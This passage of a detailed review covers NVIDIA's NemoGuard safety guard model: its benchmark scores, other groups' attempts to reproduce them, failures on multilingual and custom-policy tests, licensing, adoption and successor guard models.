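Three of the seven authors, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien, returned to the question a few months later in *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025). They trained guard models to write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and tested them on policies supplied only at the time of use. Adding topic-following data raised F1 from 0.871 to 0.893 for a model trained on WildGuard's data, and from 0.861 to 0.872 for one trained on Aegis 2.0. The standard deviation between runs was up to 0.013, so only the larger gain is distinguishable from the variation between runs.

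Sreedhar and colleagues also compared an Aegis 2.0 model without reasoning to untuned Llama 3.1. On a test with added prohibitions, such as a ban on tax advice, tuning raised F1 from 0.746 to 0.874. On another test, where policies allow content that a standard taxonomy forbids, such as slurs in a game or graphic descriptions in a film script, tuning lowered F1 from 0.822 to 0.800. The drop is small, but it suggests that an operator can tighten the policy through the prompt more easily than loosen it.

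### WildGuard's part in the labels

WildGuard influenced both the training labels and the tests. Its licence kept NVIDIA's team from using its labels in the released data, so they looked for open models that agreed with it. They tried four models and eight prompt templates on 2,000 random samples, and chose the combination whose labels correlated best with WildGuard's. They then scored AegisGuard on WildGuard's test set and on XSTest replies from the same group. A critic could say that AegisGuard did well on replies because the models that labelled its training data were chosen for their agreement with WildGuard.

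The other tests in the paper don't settle this. The OpenAI set has only prompts, and the vote affects only replies. NVIDIA's own test set has replies, but their labels come from the same three voting models.

In a more informative ablation, the team trained a version directly on WildGuard's labels. If the tests rewarded agreement with WildGuard, this version should have beaten the one trained on voted labels. It did on XSTest (0.926 to 0.847), but it scored slightly lower on WildGuard's own replies (0.758 to 0.771). The objection therefore has some force for XSTest but little for WildGuard's replies.

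It also matters less for the ablation than for the ranking of models. Whole-exchange labels fail because they mark refusals as unsafe, and any competent labeller would fix that, whether or not its labels matched WildGuard's on harder cases. AegisGuard's lead of 0.057 over Llama Guard 3 on WildGuard's replies is small enough that similar labelling of borderline cases could explain part of it. Reply sets from other groups are a better check. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, NemoGuard leads Llama Guard 3 by more than 0.10 on both BeaverTails and SafeRLHF, but trails it by 0.03 on HarmBench.

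### Which version NVIDIA released

NemoGuard appears to be the version of AegisGuard trained with topic-following data. NVIDIA lists about 25,000 ordinary samples, 5,000 refusals and 8,000 topic-following samples in its training data, so roughly a fifth of the samples were about staying on topic. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives NemoGuard scores of 81.0, 81.6, 77.5 and 86.2 on the four outside tests, exactly the figures for AegisGuard with topic-following data. This match suggests that Qwen's team copied the numbers from the paper, so it is evidence of which version they took NemoGuard to be and not a separate measurement.

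The prompt on NVIDIA's card fits the plain AegisGuard better, because it lists the 23 category names without descriptions, whereas Ghosh and colleagues wrote that they trained the topic-following version with descriptions. NVIDIA may have retrained the released model with the shorter prompt, or it may recommend a different format from the one used in training. An operator who adds a category should try it both as a bare name and with a full description, since the paper's results for new categories all come from descriptions.

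## Tests by other groups, and the models' release and use

Other groups have tried to reproduce the scores NVIDIA reported for NemoGuard. In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) at the University of Maryland and the bank Capital One used NemoGuard as a baseline for their own guard model. They tested NemoGuard only on chatbot replies. They wrote that they could reproduce every score NVIDIA had reported except the one on WildGuard's replies, where they measured an F1 of 0.645 and NVIDIA had published 0.775.

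### The missing reply rating

Hoover and colleagues found that a number of NemoGuard's answers had a "User Safety" rating but no "Response Safety" rating. A program that scores replies reads the second field, so it has to use a default when that field is missing. Defaulting to "safe" misses every harmful reply in that group, while defaulting to "unsafe" raises a false alarm on every harmless one.

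A rough calculation shows how many incomplete answers would lower F1 by 13 points, from 0.775 to 0.645. WildGuard's test has 1,689 replies, of which 16.7% are unsafe. The calculation assumes that NemoGuard's precision and recall are both 0.775 when it answers fully, and that ratings go missing at random. If the program counts a missing rating as safe, F1 falls to 0.645 once about 29% of the answers are incomplete. If it counts a missing rating as unsafe, about 9% is enough, because most replies in the test are harmless. Hoover and colleagues gave neither the share of incomplete answers nor the rule they used.

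The prompt printed in *DynaGuard* may have contributed to the failure. NVIDIA's template calls for both a "User Safety" and a "Response Safety" rating, with the second left out only when there is no reply to check. The *DynaGuard* version also calls for both ratings at the top, but the output format at the bottom lists only "Response Safety" and the categories. That format conflicts with NemoGuard's training, in which it learned to write "User Safety" first. The failure could be rarer with NVIDIA's exact wording, though operators who adapt the template may well make similar edits.

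The figure of 0.645 is uncertain. It is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of 7.7 points, compared with 0.4 for WildGuard and 1.4 for Llama Guard 3 on the same test. A 95% confidence interval for the average goes from about 0.45 to 0.84, which includes NVIDIA's 0.775. The finding that some answers are incomplete is more reliable. Software that blocks a reply only when the field reads "unsafe" will let a reply through when the field is absent. An easy fix is to treat a missing rating as an error whenever the software sent a reply, and to query the model again.

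Hoover and colleagues also reproduced the rest of NVIDIA's results less completely than they suggested. They measured 0.882 on XSTest, close to NVIDIA's 0.862, but only 0.806 on the replies in NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0 test set, where NVIDIA had reported 0.866 for AegisGuard.

### Which later scores are new

NemoGuard's scores are less well confirmed than its appearance in many comparison tables from 2025 and 2026 suggests. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* repeats NVIDIA's four scores on outside tests. It also includes results that NVIDIA's paper does not have, such as those on HarmBench, BeaverTails and several non-English sets, and Qwen's team presumably measured these itself.

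Later papers reused Qwen's table. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) lists nine scores for NemoGuard without naming a source, and all nine match Qwen's exactly. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) credits NemoGuard's reply scores to Qwen's report in its table notes. The notes credit the prompt scores to the team's earlier HaloGuard paper, where all seven are also the same as Qwen's. Neither 2026 paper seems to contain any new measurements of NemoGuard.

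The three tables therefore amount to one set of measurements, some of which NVIDIA made itself. Lenin and colleagues still listed 0.775 for WildGuard's replies, the score that Hoover and colleagues had failed to reproduce.

### What fresh tests found

*YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), which presents a guard model from the Alibaba-AAIG group, provides a better check. The paper's scores for NemoGuard differ from NVIDIA's on every test they share, so the group evidently ran the model itself. NVIDIA's figures in the last two rows below are for the AegisGuard version without topic-following data.

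| Test (F1) | NVIDIA | Maryland and Capital One | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI prompts | 0.810 | – | 0.757 |
| WildGuard prompts | 0.816 | – | 0.807 |
| WildGuard replies | 0.775 | 0.645 | 0.708 |
| XSTest replies | 0.862 | 0.882 | 0.850 |
| Aegis 2.0 prompts | 0.868 | – | 0.863 |
| Aegis 2.0 replies | 0.866 | 0.806 | 0.854 |

Four of Alibaba's six scores are within 0.012 of NVIDIA's, and the other two are clearly lower. The drop on WildGuard's replies probably comes partly from Alibaba's setup, because the WildGuard model and Llama Guard 3 also scored 0.03 to 0.04 lower there than NVIDIA reported. NemoGuard beat Llama Guard 3 by 0.041 on that test, compared with 0.075 in NVIDIA's results, but it no longer beat WildGuard.

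Across all of Alibaba's general tests, NemoGuard averaged 0.743 on prompts and 0.769 on replies. Llama Guard 3 averaged 0.736 and 0.728, and WildGuard 0.766 on both. This fits NVIDIA's claim that its model surpasses Llama Guard 3 and is roughly level with WildGuard, though its lead over Llama Guard 3 on prompts is tiny. In the *DynaGuard* tests, however, NemoGuard averaged 0.723 over six sets of replies, about the same as Llama Guard 3 (0.721) and well behind WildGuard (0.800). Incomplete answers may have lowered NemoGuard's average here too.

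Such comparisons are valid only within one table. On SafeRLHF, Alibaba's group gave NemoGuard 0.917 and Qwen's team gave it 0.576. Llama Guard 3 also scored much higher in Alibaba's table (0.889) than in Qwen's (0.452), so the two teams must have used different samples or labels under the same name.

Alibaba's group also tested guard models on prompts that sound harmful but mostly are not, and NemoGuard's F1 was 0.066. If it caught nearly all of the unsafe prompts, about 97% of its flags were false alarms. Several newer models did about as badly, including gpt-oss-safeguard at 0.058, but Llama Guard 3 reached 0.367. The result is disappointing for a model that NVIDIA trained to let ambiguous text through, and it suggests that counting ambiguous examples as safe is not enough to teach a model when alarming words are harmless.

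### Languages other than English

NVIDIA's card describes the base model, Llama 3.1, as multilingual, but the Aegis 2.0 data is mostly English. Qwen's team measured what this does to NemoGuard on RTP-LX, a set of toxic and harmless prompts in 40 languages, and on PolyGuard's translated chatbot replies:

| Language | RTP-LX prompts (F1) | PolyGuard replies (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.954 | 0.769 |
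| Spanish | 0.781 | 0.720 |
| Chinese | 0.774 | 0.690 |
| Japanese | 0.534 | 0.657 |
| Arabic | 0.211 | 0.636 |
| Average of all languages | 0.427 | 0.695 |

On RTP-LX, NemoGuard had the best English score of the models compared and one of the worst Arabic scores. Its Arabic F1 was 0.211, which means that it caught about 12% of the toxic prompts if nearly all of its flags were correct, compared with about 91% in English. WildGuard had the same weakness, with an F1 of 0.173 in Arabic. Scores on replies fell much less in Arabic, and the reason isn't clear from the results.

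Alibaba's rerun supports the general picture, with NemoGuard scoring 0.480 on RTP-LX prompts, 0.575 on PolyGuard's prompts and 0.644 on PolyGuard's replies. An operator with Arabic- or Indonesian-speaking users would be unwise to rely on this model to screen those users' prompts.

### Rules that an operator writes

According to NVIDIA's model card, operators can add new risk categories and policies in the prompt, and the developers' own test of four new categories went fairly well. Hoover and colleagues set a much harder test, writing 543 dialogues between customers and business chatbots, each with a policy that the chatbot had to follow. One policy, for a gym, forbids revealing members' appointment times to other users, and in the dialogue a customer works out another member's appointment time by asking for slots that depend on it. Half of the policies have ten or more rules, and the longest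 has 91.

The team gave NemoGuard the whole policy as a 24th category. NemoGuard's F1 was 0.237, with a standard deviation of 9 points between runs. WildGuard scored 0.209 and Llama Guard 3 0.131. Qwen3-8B, a general chat model of the same size with no guard training, scored 0.607, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored 0.701.

The comparison isn't quite even, because the general models could reason in writing before they answered, and NemoGuard might do better with one category per rule. Still, the gap is very large. NVIDIA's four new categories were topics, such as medical advice, which a model can often recognise from a single message. A rule about refunds or appointments can require a model to track several turns and combine facts from them, and NemoGuard's training on safety and topic-following included nothing very similar.

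Hoover and colleagues also had guards check whether a small chat model had followed its instructions, for example on formatting. When a guard flagged a response, the chat model tried again. The share of correctly followed instructions was 57.3% without a guard, the same with NemoGuard, and 63.8% with Hoover and colleagues' own model.

### Why a high score on Aegis 2.0 says little

NVIDIA's team drew the 1,984 test samples from the same pool as the training data, with the same prompt sources, annotators, policy and voting models. A model trained on this data learns the labellers' habits along with whatever it learns about harm, and both raise its test score.

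Qwen's table shows the effect. NemoGuard has the highest score on Aegis 2.0 replies, 0.876 to WildGuard's 0.832, but it trails WildGuard by 0.059 on BeaverTails and by 0.066 on SafeRLHF. Ghosh and colleagues noted that every rival model did worse than theirs on the Aegis 2.0 test, and described the rivals as working outside their own training data. That difference in training data is also a reason not to use the test to rank NVIDIA's models.

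Training on Aegis 2.0 doesn't guarantee a high score on it. Hoover and colleagues included the dataset in their training mix, but their 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.805 on the dataset's replies, below WildGuard's 0.830. A high score from a model trained on Aegis 2.0 also doesn't show how well that model would do on text that other people wrote and labelled.

### Where newer guards stand

NemoGuard is no longer among the highest-scoring guard models. In Alibaba's tests, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard averaged 0.777 on prompts and 0.836 on replies in its strict mode, and Alibaba's own model averaged 0.828 and 0.857. Alibaba's model has an advantage on the S-Eval tests because its taxonomy and much of its training data came from S-Eval. *Yuvion LLM* (2026) applied Alibaba's test protocol, with 28 datasets, to another new model. That model scored 54.1%, ahead of NemoGuard but behind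 Qwen3Guard at 58.2% and gpt-oss-safeguard at 64.0%.

GLiGuard, a much smaller model with 0.3 billion parameters, has also outscored NemoGuard. Zaratiana and colleagues reported an average F1 of 0.827 for GLiGuard on four sets of replies and listed 0.759 for NemoGuard. GLiGuard scores all its labels at once instead of writing out an answer word by word. It processed 133 texts per second in batches of four, compared with 8.2 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. They did not time NemoGuard, but it is about the same size as that Qwen3Guard model and also writes out its answers.

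Lenin and colleagues reported a score of 0.836 on six sets of replies for their model, which has 0.8 billion parameters, and listed 0.781 for NemoGuard. Their model's score is probably inflated, because they studied its errors on those six sets, wrote new training examples based on them, and then reported scores on the same sets.

They reviewed 3,107 mistakes that an intermediate version had made on the benchmarks and blamed the model for only 66.6% of them. They thought the benchmark's label was wrong in 19.4% of cases and attributed the mismatch to a difference in policy in 18.1%, with some overlap between the groups. They were judging by their own policy, so another team would have counted differently. Even so, so many of the answers are open to dispute that a gap of one or two points between guard models is hard to take seriously.

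### Release and licences

NVIDIA released NemoGuard as a LoRA adapter on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The download contains only the added weights, which cover the attention and feed-forward layers and the output layer. At rank 16, these total about 44 million, roughly half a percent of the 8 billion weights in Llama 3.1. As with the 2024 pair, users have to get the base model, here Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, separately. NVIDIA also offers NemoGuard as a ready-made container called a NIM, which runs faster on NVIDIA hardware.

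NVIDIA's Open Model License governs use of the adapter, and Meta's Llama 3.1 Community License governs use of the base model. NVIDIA's model card lists Varshney and Ghosh as the contacts for questions.

NVIDIA later renamed the model Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 and its training data the Nemotron Content Safety Dataset V2. Other groups use different names for the model, so searching for only one will miss much of the evidence. Qwen's team shortened the name to NemoGuard-8B, Alibaba's group used NemotronGuardV2-8B, and *GuardReasoner-VL* (2025) lists an "Aegis Guard 2.0 8B" that appears to be the same model.

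NVIDIA warns in the card that an adversarial prompt can cause the guard to rate unsafe text as safe. It answered "None of the Above" when asked which groups it had tested for comparable results and what it had done against unwanted bias. An operator would have to check separately whether the model flags, say, one dialect of English more often than another.

### Use

Hugging Face has counted 1,563 downloads of NemoGuard in one month. This count excludes people who use the NIM container and may include the same user many times, so it is a poor measure of how many chatbots the model protects. The model card has no notice that support will end.

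In the clearest case of product use, NVIDIA included the 2024 defensive model in the guardrail for Cosmos 1.0, its family of models that generate video of physical scenes. The choice makes sense if blocking a harmless video prompt does little harm, and it shows that the adapter works as part of a larger system. It isn't an independent endorsement, because NVIDIA was choosing its own model. Researchers elsewhere use the two versions mainly for comparison. *GuardReasoner-VL*, for example, includes both among its 16 text-only baselines.

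Adoption is even weaker evidence of accuracy. A company may choose a guard model for its licence, speed or compatibility with existing software. Once the filter is running, the company learns of false alarms through complaints, but harmful messages that the filter misses go unnoticed unless somebody reviews the traffic by hand.

### Successors

NVIDIA has since released at least three more guard models. According to *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Safety-Guard-8B-v3 keeps the Llama 3.1 base and the LoRA method but is trained on a new synthetic dataset in several languages, which addresses NemoGuard's most obvious weakness. Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B uses Google's smaller Gemma 3 as its base. NVIDIA trained it on reasoning that Qwen3-32B wrote for the Aegis 2.0 and topic-following data, and operators can give it their own policy. In tests by Alibaba's group, it had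 an F1 of 0.806 on non-English prompts, compared with 0.527 for NemoGuard. Since the safety data was the same, the gain must come from the new base model, the reasoning or both. On prompts that only sound harmful, it did little better than NemoGuard, with an F1 of 0.106 compared with 0.066. Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety (2026), also with 4 billion parameters, is multimodal and accepts custom policies too. It averages 0.802 on the six sets of replies in the *HaloGuard 2.0* table, where NemoGuard has 0.781.
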